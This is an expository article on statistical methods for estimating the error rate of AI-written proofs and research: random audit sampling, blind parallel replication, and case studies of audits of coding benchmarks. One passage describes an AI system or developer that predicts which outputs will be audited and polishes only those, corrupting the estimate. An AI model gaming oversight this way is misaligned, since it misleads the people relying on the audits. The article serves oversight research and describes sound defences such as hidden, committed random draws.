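# Audit Sampling and Parallel Replication for Estimating the Correctness of AI Reasoning

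## What is estimated, and the two methods

Audit sampling and parallel replication are two methods for estimating how much of a body of reasoning is correct when nobody can check all of it. In audit sampling, people closely examine a random sample of the work and infer the share of errors in the whole. In parallel replication, another person or system redoes some of the work without seeing the original, and someone compares the results. Both methods come from older practice in factories, financial auditing and science. They now have a new use because AI systems write proofs, analyses and research papers faster than people can read them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that this volume increases the total number of errors and that rushed reviewers are less likely to catch them.

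Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 pieces of reasoning, such as mathematical proofs, and the experts qualified to judge them have time to read only 300. Anything they say about the other 9,700 is an inference, and its reliability depends on how they chose the 300 and how well they judged them.

### The quantities involved

The *unit* is whatever is judged right or wrong. Here it is a whole proof, though it could be a single claim or step. The *error rate* is the share of units in a defined population that are wrong, so 200 wrong proofs among the 10,000 give an error rate of 2 per cent.

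The error rate can differ greatly depending on whether the unit is a step or a whole proof. Suppose there are 10,000 proofs of 50 steps each, and 1 per cent of the 500,000 steps are wrong. If no proof has more than one of these 5,000 bad steps, half of the proofs contain an error. If the bad steps are concentrated fifty to a proof, only 1 per cent of the proofs do. Estimating the error rate for proofs from the error rate for steps therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

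The *sampling frame* is the list from which the experts draw their sample, such as a numbered file of all 10,000 proofs. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, states that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. Similarly, if a file holds only the proofs a developer chose to release, the experts cannot use it to draw conclusions about the attempts left out.

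The *reference answer* is the verdict that counts as true when someone scores an output, such as the joint verdict of two specialists after a full reading. It can be mistaken, and any mistake carries over into every rate computed from it.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that an auditor flags. An auditor who flags 15 of 20 flawed proofs has a sensitivity of 75 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of correct units that she passes. If she passes 95 of 100 sound proofs, her specificity is 95 per cent. When errors are rare, even a small loss of specificity can lead to more false flags than real errors in the count. In the example, with a true error rate of 2 per cent, a sample of 300 holds about 6 flawed proofs and 294 sound ones. The auditor flags four or five of the flawed proofs and about 15 of the sound ones. She therefore reports about 19 errors in 300, or just over 6 per cent,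 which is three times the true rate. A colleague who never flags a sound proof but misses half of the flawed ones would report 1 per cent.

### What it takes to check one output

Some outputs are easy to check. One multiplication confirms a factorisation, and a computer can check a *formalisation*, a translation of a claim and its proof into a language such as Lean. An evaluator can check all 10,000 such outputs and count the correct ones, so no sample is needed. However, the check may still test the wrong thing. A computer may confirm a valid formal proof of a statement that differs slightly from the theorem the system claimed, and someone has to read the statement to notice the difference.

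Other outputs can be checked, but only with a lot of expert work. A specialist may need days to check a forty-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose, but can usually say in the end whether it holds. For such work, "estimating correctness" means estimating the share of the 10,000 outputs that would pass a full expert check. Sampling suits this case because a reference answer could in principle be obtained for every output, but the budget covers only 300.

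There are also outputs that no available person can check. The argument may be too long or rest on concepts foreign to human readers. Bowkis and colleagues expect that work on aligning superhuman systems (making them reliably do what people intend) could come to depend on such arguments. Or the question may have no clear criterion of success, and people may systematically misjudge it. They call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", and one of their examples is deciding how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about a different, more capable one. Three hundred expert readings of such work would not give an error rate, because each reading would be only an opinion.

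If an output can't be checked, an estimate can only be of something related to its correctness: how often separate attempts agree, how many of the checkable parts are right, or how often the same system was right on problems with known answers. Using a track record means judging the process that produced the output rather than the output itself, a distinction that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats as central to the problem in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* It also assumes that a system that is reliable on checkable problems stays reliable on the others. Bowkis and colleagues object that measuring this carry-over directly would require scoring the harder task, which nobody can do.

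Mathematics does comparatively well on this scale. Carlsmith groups it with the natural sciences because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established, and contrasts both with philosophy and futurism, where people have little to rely on except thinking. But the boundaries depend on which specialists are available. If a subfield has only four specialists and all of them are busy, a proof in it can't be checked this year, though a good formalisation would make most of the checking easy. A real set of 10,000 outputs will probably contain all three sorts, and a single error rate for the whole set would hide that.

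### Audit sampling

The statistical side of the method comes from manufacturing. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Laboratories, asked how much inspection a buyer of mass-produced parts needs. In their worked example, lots contain 1,000 pieces and the buyer regards 5 per cent defective as the limit. The inspector examines 130 randomly chosen pieces. If he finds three defects or fewer, he accepts the lot. Otherwise, he inspects every remaining piece. A lot that is exactly 5 per cent defective then has about a 10 per cent chance of being accepted on the basis of the sample, and a worse lot has a smaller chance.

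That guarantee requires a random sample but no knowledge of the producer's past performance. Much of its appeal for AI output is that the experts need no theory of how the system reasons. Dodge and Romig also required each lot to contain only pieces made under essentially the same conditions, so a set of outputs that mixes two versions of a model, or algebra with number theory, would count as more than one lot.

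The US military used acceptance sampling on bullets during the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, recounts this history and explains that the method's main purpose is to decide whether a lot is acceptable, not to estimate its quality. Financial auditors do use samples to make estimates. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who examines 50 of an account's 1,000 items and finds $3,000 in overstatements can project $60,000 for the whole account. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international standard, calls sampling "statistical" only if auditors select items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the results.

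For the 10,000 proofs the procedure runs as follows.

1. **Fix the outputs.** The auditors freeze the list before anyone draws from it, and write down what counts as an error. They have to settle in advance whether a gap that a competent reader could fill is one, and whether a bad proof of a true theorem is.
2. **Draw at random.** A random-number generator picks 300 proofs, each with the same chance. Experts will want to look at the suspicious or important ones, and they may, but the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on audit evidence, bars auditors from projecting results from hand-picked items to the population.
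3. **Examine.** Every proof in the sample gets the full check. Some will defeat the experts, and replacing those with easier ones would bias the result. The FRC standard tells an auditor who cannot test a selected item, by the planned procedure or a suitable alternative, to count it as an error. The PCAOB is a little more lenient: the auditor may leave the item unexamined if counting it as wrong would not change the conclusion.
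4. **Infer.** Six errors in 300 give an estimate of 2 per cent, or about 200 wrong proofs in the pile, together with an upper bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence.

Auditors may also sample separately within groups, such as short proofs and long ones. They then project each group's result onto that group alone and combine the projections.

Auditing standards distinguish two kinds of risk. *Sampling risk* is the chance that the 300 are unlike the 10,000, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Nonsampling risk* covers every other source of error, such as an auditor examining a misstatement and failing to recognise it. A larger sample does not reduce this risk. The PCAOB observes that a procedure that misses misstatements in this way would be ineffective even if the auditor examined every item, though it considers that good planning and supervision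 can make the risk negligible. That may be reasonable for invoices, but it is much less clear for long machine-written arguments.

### Parallel replication

Auditors also use a related method called "reperformance", which the PCAOB standard on evidence defines as the independent execution of procedures or controls that company staff originally performed. The method also has roots in science, where the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that different disciplines use the two words in its title in opposite senses. The report uses *reproducibility* to mean getting consistent results from the same data and code, and *replicability* to mean getting them from a new study with its own data.

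A proof fits neither definition well. There are no new data to collect, and rerunning the same steps would only repeat any mistake in them. A *replicate* of a piece of reasoning is a new attempt from the same premises, made without seeing the first. It is closer to reperformance than to a second experiment.

1. **Choose a question or a step.** It can be the whole theorem, or one lemma on which the proof turns. The wording matters, because "prove that this holds" gives the answer away, and "does this hold?" does not.
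2. **Redo it blind.** A mathematician or another AI system receives the question and the permitted premises, and neither the original argument nor its conclusion.
3. **Compare.** Numbers and yes-or-no answers are easy to compare. For longer arguments someone has to decide beforehand what agreement means, and the answer may be a matter of degree.
4. **Reconcile.** Where the attempts differ, a person traces them back to the point at which they part and works out which is wrong.

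Most of the expert time goes to reconciling attempts that disagree. In empirical science, a failed replication may point to an error or to a real, unsuspected source of variation, and the National Academies insist on further investigation before anyone concludes which. In mathematics, by contrast, if two attempts give contradictory answers to the same precise question, at least one of them is wrong, although the disagreement alone does not show which.

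Because a machine can make the second attempt, replication can cover all 10,000 questions. Suppose a second system disagrees with the original on 250 of them. The experts can reconcile all of these within their budget of 300, but nobody has read the 9,750 proofs on which the two systems agree. The National Academies illustrate the difficulty with an archery target. Three arrows close together in the outer ring are precise but inaccurate, and an observer who does not know where the bull's-eye is cannot tell them from three good shots. Similarly, two systems that learned from the same material may well give the same wrong answer.

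### The pile and the single proof

An error rate describes a whole body of work. If the sample puts it at 2 per cent, a proof picked at random has about a 98 per cent chance of being right. But people usually want to know about a particular proof, such as number 7,412, which claims to settle a famous conjecture. Everything that makes it interesting (its difficulty, its length, the failure of earlier attempts) also makes it unlike the typical proof, so the audit provides very little evidence about it unless it was in the sample. The audit also lets the experts repair only the six flawed proofs they found. If the estimate is right, about 194 others remain uncorrected.

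Dodge and Romig wrote that sampling presupposes a buyer who can accept a few defective pieces, and that anyone who needs every piece to conform must inspect every piece. The PCAOB has auditors examine separately every item for which no sampling risk is acceptable, such as one large enough to distort the accounts on its own. For AI reasoning, the equivalent would be a theorem on which hundreds of later results depend. Replication is better suited to such a case because a disagreement is evidence about that particular output, and the experts can commission several attempts at one proof if it is important enough.

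### Where opinions divide

There are four positions on how far these estimates can be trusted. Supporters of random audits hold that a random sample and careful human readers give the soundest estimate available. Supporters of parallel replication put more weight on blind second attempts, which cannot be misled by a fluent but mistaken argument. A third group would have AI systems write their reasoning in pieces that a person can spot-check. Sceptics answer that both methods miss the worst errors. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI-written safety research. They say that training for human approval leaves behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch, and that systems with shared weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.

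Much of the disagreement is about facts. Random audits are of little use if human auditors miss the errors in the work they check. Replication is less informative if separate attempts have *correlated errors*, meaning they share mistakes more often than they would by chance. The budget of 300 would matter far less if an *AI judge*, a model that scores another model's output, could do most of the auditing. And every estimate from a sample assumes that the sample represents what was left out, including rare disasters and whatever the system produces next month. These assumptions can be tested on a real set of 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI system.

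## The case for random audits

Supporters of random audits argue that the only randomness in an audit comes from choosing the sample, a step the experts control. In the running example, a fixed number of the 10,000 proofs are wrong, and chance enters only when a random-number generator picks the 300 that the experts will read. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, build their mathematics on this idea, treating the items as fixed, deriving every probability from the random order of observation, and assuming nothing about the distribution of the values.

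If the sample is random and the verdicts are correct, the audit works as well for a system that has learned to write convincing nonsense as for one that reasons carefully.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give this reason for making random human audits the default whenever there is money for them. They studied AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, on a partly simulated benchmark. One method corrected an AI judge's scores with error rates measured on other agents' work. Its average error reached 24.5 percentage points for one agent, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates that included a random audit had an average error below 0.3 points. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) applies the same principle to AI-generated labels for cells in tissue images. Its guarantee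 depends only on the random choice of cells for expert review, so it still holds when the workflow changes, though only in the long run.

If auditors overlook some errors, the bounds below limit only the errors they would have recognised.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share *p* of the proofs is wrong. A randomly chosen proof is then sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the experts find no errors, they can ask how large *p* could be before such a result became implausible. At 95 per cent confidence, "implausible" means a chance below 5 per cent, so the upper bound is the solution of

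(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The bound is 5.03 per cent for *n* = 58 and 4.95 per cent for *n* = 59, so 59 is the fewest clean audits that can rule out an error rate of 5 per cent. For *n* = 300 the bound is 0.99 per cent.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1 per cent for 300 clean audits. Reducing the bound to a tenth of its value takes ten times as many audits, which makes very rare failures a separate problem.

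The formula is also useful for checking reassuring results from small samples. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed 24 randomly chosen facts that an AI system had extracted from clinical-trial protocols, and confirmed all 24. The upper bound on the error rate is still 11.7 per cent, so more than one fact in ten could have been wrong. The bound does not cover the 40 items with the lowest confidence scores, which the experts had set aside for separate review.

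The 95 per cent confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is over many audits. Auditors who always use it will state a bound below the true error rate in at most one audit in twenty, but they can't tell from the sample whether the current audit is one of those.

### Samples that contain errors

Most real samples will contain a few errors. The statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method for this case in 1934. If the experts find *k* errors in *n* audits, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which finding *k* or fewer would have a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

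Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* proofs from *n*. When *k* = 0, the sum has one term and the equation reduces to the one for a clean sample. A computer can solve the other cases quickly. The results for 300 audits are as follows.

| Errors found in 300 | Estimated error rate | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
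| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.56% |
| 6 | 2% | 3.9% |

Three errors in 300 give an estimate of 1 per cent and an upper bound near 2.6 per cent. An auditor who also wants a lower bound can split the 5 per cent chance of missing the true error rate between the two ends, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.21 to 2.89 per cent. The method is called "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when errors are few.

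### How the size of the file matters

The binomial formula treats the draws as independent, as if the experts put each proof back after reading it. In practice nobody reads the same proof twice for one audit, and each reading removes a proof from the unknown part of the file. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give the probabilities for this case, which follow the hypergeometric distribution. If *D* of *N* proofs are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* misses all of them is

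C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

With *N* = 10,000 and *n* = 300, this chance is 5.1 per cent for *D* = 97 and just under 5 per cent for *D* = 98. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives an upper limit of 97 wrong proofs at 95 per cent confidence. The simpler formula gives 99, so the correction hardly matters here. It matters much more when the sample is a large part of the file. If there were only 600 proofs in all, a clean sample of 300 would give an upper limit of four wrong proofs.

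For large files, the bound on the error rate depends almost entirely on the number of audits. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen proofs and find no errors, they can rule out an error rate of 1 per cent, whether the file holds ten thousand proofs or ten million. This is very useful when output grows faster than the supply of experts. However, an error rate just under 1 per cent would still leave nearly 100,000 wrong proofs in a file of ten million.

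Sampling is much less useful when someone needs a body of work to contain no errors at all. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks five randomly chosen claims in a document and passes it if all five hold. If two claims are false, a document of 10 claims passes 22 per cent of the time and one of 80 claims passes 88 per cent of the time. If half of all documents are free of errors and the other half contain two false claims each, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be 80 per cent sure that a passed document is free of errors. Because the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the document's length, a fixed number of checks can bound the share of errors in a growing body of work but can't show that it has none.

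### Fixing the outputs and hiding the draw

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 proofs are wrong, and the developer learns which 300 the experts will read. The developer's staff reread those 300 and fix the 15 or so that are wrong. The experts then find no errors and report an upper bound of 1 per cent on the error rate, although the true rate is still close to 5 per cent. The experts judged every proof correctly, but the repaired sample no longer represented the full set. The same thing happens if an AI system can predict which of its outputs people will examine and works harder on those.

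To prevent this, the developer hands over the complete file before the draw, and the auditors make the draw unpredictable. The developer can publish a hash of the file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The auditors then roll dice in public and use the result to start the random-number generator. Anyone can rerun the generator later and confirm that it picks the same proofs.

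The auditors should also commit to a single sample. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a sample of 59 will contain no errors about one time in twenty. A developer who privately commissions twenty such samples has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one error-free sample to publish.

Randomness also makes the result convincing to outsiders. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who knows every misstatement in a company's accounts and wants to convince an observer by revealing as few items as possible. If this person chooses the items by a fixed rule, a sceptical observer will not be convinced until almost all of the money is accounted for, but a random choice can convince the observer much sooner. By the same reasoning, a developer who selects and checks 300 of 10,000 proofs itself gives outsiders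 very little evidence about the other 9,700.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) is a modest-scale example of good practice. The researchers drew 400 pairs of test cases uniformly at random, without replacement, from a fixed list of 6,913. Three reviewers judged each pair without seeing the AI models' judgments or one another's answers, and discussed their disagreements only afterward. The researchers note that the reviewers took the original labels as correct, so the audit does not show that every label in the collection is right.

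An audit of a frozen file supports a conclusion about that file. The conclusion extends to what the same system produces next month only if the system also stays unchanged and its future tasks resemble the ones in the file.

### Three ways to spend the budget better

A simple random draw gives every proof the same chance of selection. Auditors often know in advance that some proofs are more likely to be wrong, or would do more damage if they were. They can give those proofs a higher chance of selection without losing the guarantee, as long as they keep the selection random and record each proof's chance.

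**Stratification.** Sampling separately within groups, or strata, saves readings when the groups have very different error rates. Suppose 8,000 of the proofs are short, with an error rate of 1 per cent, and 2,000 are long, with an error rate of 10 per cent. The overall rate is 2.8 per cent. A simple random sample of 300 estimates it with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.95 percentage points. Sampling the two groups in proportion to their size, 240 short and 60 long, lowers this only to 0.93. The best division is 171 short and 129 long, which gives 0.81. A simple random sample would need about 420 readings to do as well.

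The rule behind that division, Neyman allocation, makes the number of audits in a group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. For right-or-wrong verdicts the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of the group that is wrong, and it is largest when that fraction is half. Nobody knows these values beforehand, so auditors first take a small pilot sample from each group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, point out that simply pooling the pilot with the later sample can bias the result, because the pilot results determined where the later audits went. They instead count the pilot items as known and use the second sample only to estimate the rest of each group.

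Choi and colleagues also show that strata can be useful even when auditors form them from unreliable information. They grouped answers to multiple-choice questions by the AI model's stated confidence. The models were often overconfident, but this did not bias the estimates, because the auditors used confidence only to sort the answers and then sampled at random within each group. The division of audits among the groups mattered more. In simulated audits of 200 answers from a model whose true accuracy was 80.5 per cent, sampling in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.46 points, and the ideal Neyman division gave 2.41. Giving every group the same number of audits gave 4.56, because many of the audits went to small groups. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so a poorly planned stratified audit can be less accurate than a simple random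 sample.

**Sampling by stakes.** Financial auditors care more about the share of money misstated than about the share of invoices. In monetary-unit sampling, they draw individual dollars at random and examine the whole invoice that each drawn dollar belongs to. A $100,000 invoice is a thousand times as likely to be selected on any one draw as a $100 invoice. Shekhar and colleagues compared this method with uniform sampling in simulations where large transactions were ten to a thousand times the size of small ones. Sampling by value gave tighter results in all four settings. With uniform sampling and no other information, auditors had to examine every transaction to narrow the misstated share to an interval five percentage points wide.

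For proofs, the stakes might be the number of later results that depend on each one. Suppose 100 foundational theorems have a weight of 100 each and the other 9,900 proofs have a weight of 1, for a total of 19,900. The experts make 300 draws with probability proportional to weight, allowing repeats. They will read about 78 of the foundational theorems and 149 of the other proofs. If they find no errors, the clean-sample formula limits the wrong proofs to at most 0.99 per cent of the total weight, which allows no more than one false foundational theorem. A clean uniform sample of 300 allows up to 97 wrong proofs, all of which could be foundational.

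The experts can also use such a sample to estimate the total number of errors. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator does this by dividing each error they find by its chance of selection. A foundational theorem had a 78 per cent chance of selection, so a false one counts as 1/0.78, or about 1.3 errors. A minor proof had a 1.5 per cent chance, so a wrong one counts as about 67. The estimate is right on average, but a single wrong minor proof changes it a great deal, so a sample weighted by stakes is poorly suited to counting errors. If there really are only 100 foundational theorems, the experts would do better to read all of them and use the remaining 200 audits to sample the rest. Weighted sampling is most useful when there are too many important items to read them all.

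**Sequential audits.** Expert time is expensive, so auditors would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But the bounds given so far assume a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor who recalculates after every proof, and stops when the result looks good, is more likely to be misled by chance. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating an ordinary 95 per cent interval after each of up to 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5 per cent of the audits.

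The remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with a 95 per cent probability that every one contains the true value. Shekhar and colleagues build theirs from imaginary bets. To test whether the error rate could be 5 per cent, a gambler starts with $1 and bets before each audit that the next proof will be sound, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 5 per cent. If the rate is 5 per cent or higher, she can't expect to gain, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. The auditors may therefore rule out 5 per cent whenever she reaches $20.

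If the gambler stakes all her money each time, every sound proof multiplies it by 1/0.95. She passes $20 after 59 sound proofs, the same number as in the fixed plan, but a single error bankrupts her. If she stakes half, each sound proof multiplies her money by 1.026 and each error halves it. She then needs 116 sound proofs if there are no errors, or 143 if there is one, which makes 144 audits in total. Auditors who planned from the start to allow one error would need 93, so being free to look at any time takes 51 more audits. In the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the confidence sequence contained the true value throughout in 99.5 per cent of the audits, but its final intervals were wider on average than ordinary confidence intervals.

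A random audit needs fewer checks when the evidence is lopsided. In an example from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 61 draws from an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red, were enough to conclude that most of the balls were green. Auditors can also change their plan as they go and spend more effort where errors have turned up. Under the condition given in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the chance of auditing an item may depend on everything the auditors have seen so far, including the opinions of AI judges, but not on the item's own unseen verdict.

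### When one cause spoils many outputs

AI systems often repeat themselves. Suppose the 10,000 proofs rely on 100 lemmas, each lemma supports 100 proofs, and one lemma is false. Then 100 proofs are wrong for the same reason.

If the experts draw 300 proofs individually from the whole file, their chance of missing all 100 bad proofs is 4.7 per cent, whether or not the errors are related. But specialists prefer to read related proofs together, since they have to learn the background only once. Suppose they draw three lemmas at random and read all 100 proofs that rely on each. They again read 300 proofs, but they make only three independent observations, so they miss the false lemma 97 per cent of the time.

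Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, and effective sample size = *n* / design effect.

Here *m* is the number of units that the auditors read from each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the verdicts within a cluster are. It is 0 if proofs in the same cluster are no more alike than proofs in different ones, and 1 if all the proofs in a cluster get the same verdict. In the example, *m* = 100 and ρ = 1, so the design effect is 100 and the effective sample size is 3. The upper bound from a clean sample of three is 63 per cent. In a milder case, with ten proofs from each of 30 clusters and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 55. The bound from a clean sample is then just over 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for 300 independent audits.

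Clustering also matters when people generalise about a system from a limited set of tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated a contest between eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Results on tasks from the same repository tended to be similar. When all 400 tasks were treated as independent, the analysis produced at least one false difference between the systems in 18.8 per cent of runs, against an intended limit of 5 per cent. Treating the repository as the unit of analysis reduced this to 3.5 per cent.

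A clean sample can't be used to estimate ρ, because all of its verdicts are the same. Auditors with no outside information about ρ can cautiously assume it is 1 and count each cluster as a single audit. If the conclusion concerns only the file, they can avoid the problem by drawing proofs one at a time from the whole file, though this requires more reading.

### What a hand-picked sample cannot show

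Two audits by OpenAI show how much random selection matters. Both examined programming tests in which an AI model has to change software and hidden checks test whether the change works. A faulty check may reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. The unit in these audits is a test problem, and the error rate is the share of flawed problems.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems. The flaw rate in this sample is likely to be far above the benchmark's average, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and good models tend to fail problems with faulty checks.

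The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16 per cent, are flawed, even if the other 362 are all sound. If all 362 are flawed, the figure is 89 per cent. Choi and colleagues make the general point that verdicts alone only confine the answer to a range, and that justifying an estimate within it takes a random sample. The true figure is probably much closer to 16 than to 89, since models usually solved the remaining problems. But a solved problem may still be flawed. OpenAI also reports that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and found signs that the model remembered details from its training.

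A small random sample would have removed most of this uncertainty. If the engineers had checked 60 of the other 362 problems at random and found no flaws, they could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at most 16 of the 362 were flawed. The share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark would then have been between 16 and 20 per cent.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, came closer. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter screened the whole benchmark and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigators using AI agents then judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, while a separate group of engineers counted 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30 per cent. Because the filter covered every task, this is much better evidence than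 the earlier audit, but both counts include only flagged tasks. OpenAI reports no human review of the other 445, so nobody knows how many broken tasks the filter missed. If the engineers are right about the 249, at least 34.1 per cent of the benchmark is broken, which is more than OpenAI's estimate.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) looked for faulty reference answers in a test of database queries. Besides the suspicious cases, experts examined 40 questions drawn from a group that no earlier check had covered. They found 7.5 per cent of these defective, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 20.4 per cent. The interval is wide, but the sample gives an estimate of the defect rate in a part of the test that nobody had suspected. As an illustration only, if the same 7.5 per cent applied to the 445 unflagged SWE-bench Pro tasks, about 33 more tasks would be broken and the total would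 be near 39 per cent.

Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described how developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen problems from the original SWE-bench, after which OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent of them. Because the choice was random, that figure estimates the share of the whole original benchmark that the same review would discard, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. However, it depends heavily on the definition of an error. Three people reviewed each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any one of them saw a serious flaw, a rule the company called likely to be overzealous. All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified passed this review, but about 82 later turned out to be flawed, so even three careful reviewers can miss many flaws.

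Targeted audits are still useful. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures, so it was right to read the failed problems. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what a targeted search can prove. An auditor who looks for hard cases cannot estimate average performance, but she can show that a system fails on some sizeable group of tasks, sometimes with as few as 20 observations. If she finds no weakness, that is evidence of general reliability only to the extent that her search would have found one if it existed.

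## The case for parallel replication

Every audit described so far ends with a person reading a piece of work and judging it. Supporters of parallel replication start from the cases where that judgment is least reliable. A mathematician may be unable to tell whether a 200-page machine-written argument holds, but she can often work out one piece of it, such as the value of a constant in the twelfth lemma, from the premises without looking at the machine's answer. If she gets the same number, the most likely explanation is usually that both are right, because a constant can be wrong in many ways and two parties who err independently will seldom arrive at the same wrong value.

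This argument requires a question with a definite answer and a second party that can attempt it and whose mistakes are separate from the first party's. The second party doesn't need to be better than the first, and nobody needs to recognise a mistake by reading the original reasoning.

### What the replicator repeats

The least demanding kind of replication reruns the same steps. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce published studies from the original code and data. A rerun can expose invented or miscopied numbers and results that depended on an unrecorded manual fix, but it can't expose a bad method. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, AI agents wrote research papers and supplied code to reproduce the results. Expert reviewers still rejected the papers, mainly because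 the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly.

A replicator who receives only the question and chooses their own method can expose much more. If the original proof used induction and the replicator finds a counterexample by direct computation, the proof has a gap somewhere. But if the question leaves out a necessary condition, both parties may answer the wrong question and agree, whatever methods they use. Agreement on the conclusion is also weak evidence that the original argument is sound, since a true theorem can have a bad proof.

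Repeating the work on new data tests whether a result was specific to the original sample. One agent in the Kirgis study repeated a negative finding on language models from two different families, Qwen and Llama, and it held up. But the human reviewer's main complaint was that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, which changing the model doesn't address. A later test against a rival method with the same training budget overturned the main claim of the agent's draft. Similarly, in pure mathematics, anyone can test a formula claimed for all whole numbers on numbers the author never tried, which catches many false formulas but can't prove that one is true.

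### Choosing the parts and keeping the replicator blind

To estimate an error rate for the whole body of work, replicators have to choose the parts to redo at random, for the same reason auditors do. Random selection is less useful for checking a single proof. If one of 50 steps is wrong, a replicator who redoes 10 at random has only a 20 per cent chance of redoing the wrong one. She does better to start with the steps that most of the others depend on.

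She can also choose doubtful steps, meaning those where the system reported low confidence, a reader got stuck, or two low-compute machine attempts gave different answers. Because these steps are hand-picked, a sensible plan adds a few random ones to find what the selection misses.

A replicator that isn't shown the original can still learn about it from the web, its training data or the wording of the question. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents full web access, so they used questions from unpublished papers, whose findings the agents could neither look up nor have memorised in training. The papers' authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches. By this standard, an AI system that re-proves a famous published theorem is not a blind replicator, even if nobody shows it the proof.

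### What agreement is worth

Suppose one party errs with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, independently, and each question has *w* equally likely wrong answers. Both parties are right with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Both are wrong with probability *ab*, and in that case the second party picks the same wrong answer as the first with probability 1/*w*. They therefore agree on a wrong answer with probability *ab*/*w*. The probability that an agreed answer is right is

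(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *ab*/*w*].

If both parties err 10 per cent of the time and each question has five possible wrong answers, the probability that an agreed answer is correct is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.002), or about 99.75 per cent. They are therefore wrong on about one in 400 of the questions on which they agree. If a third party with the same error rate also agrees, the probability rises to 99.99 per cent.

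| Error rate of each party | Right, given agreement (yes-or-no question) | Right, given agreement (five wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% | 99.75% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 83.3% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 69.0% |

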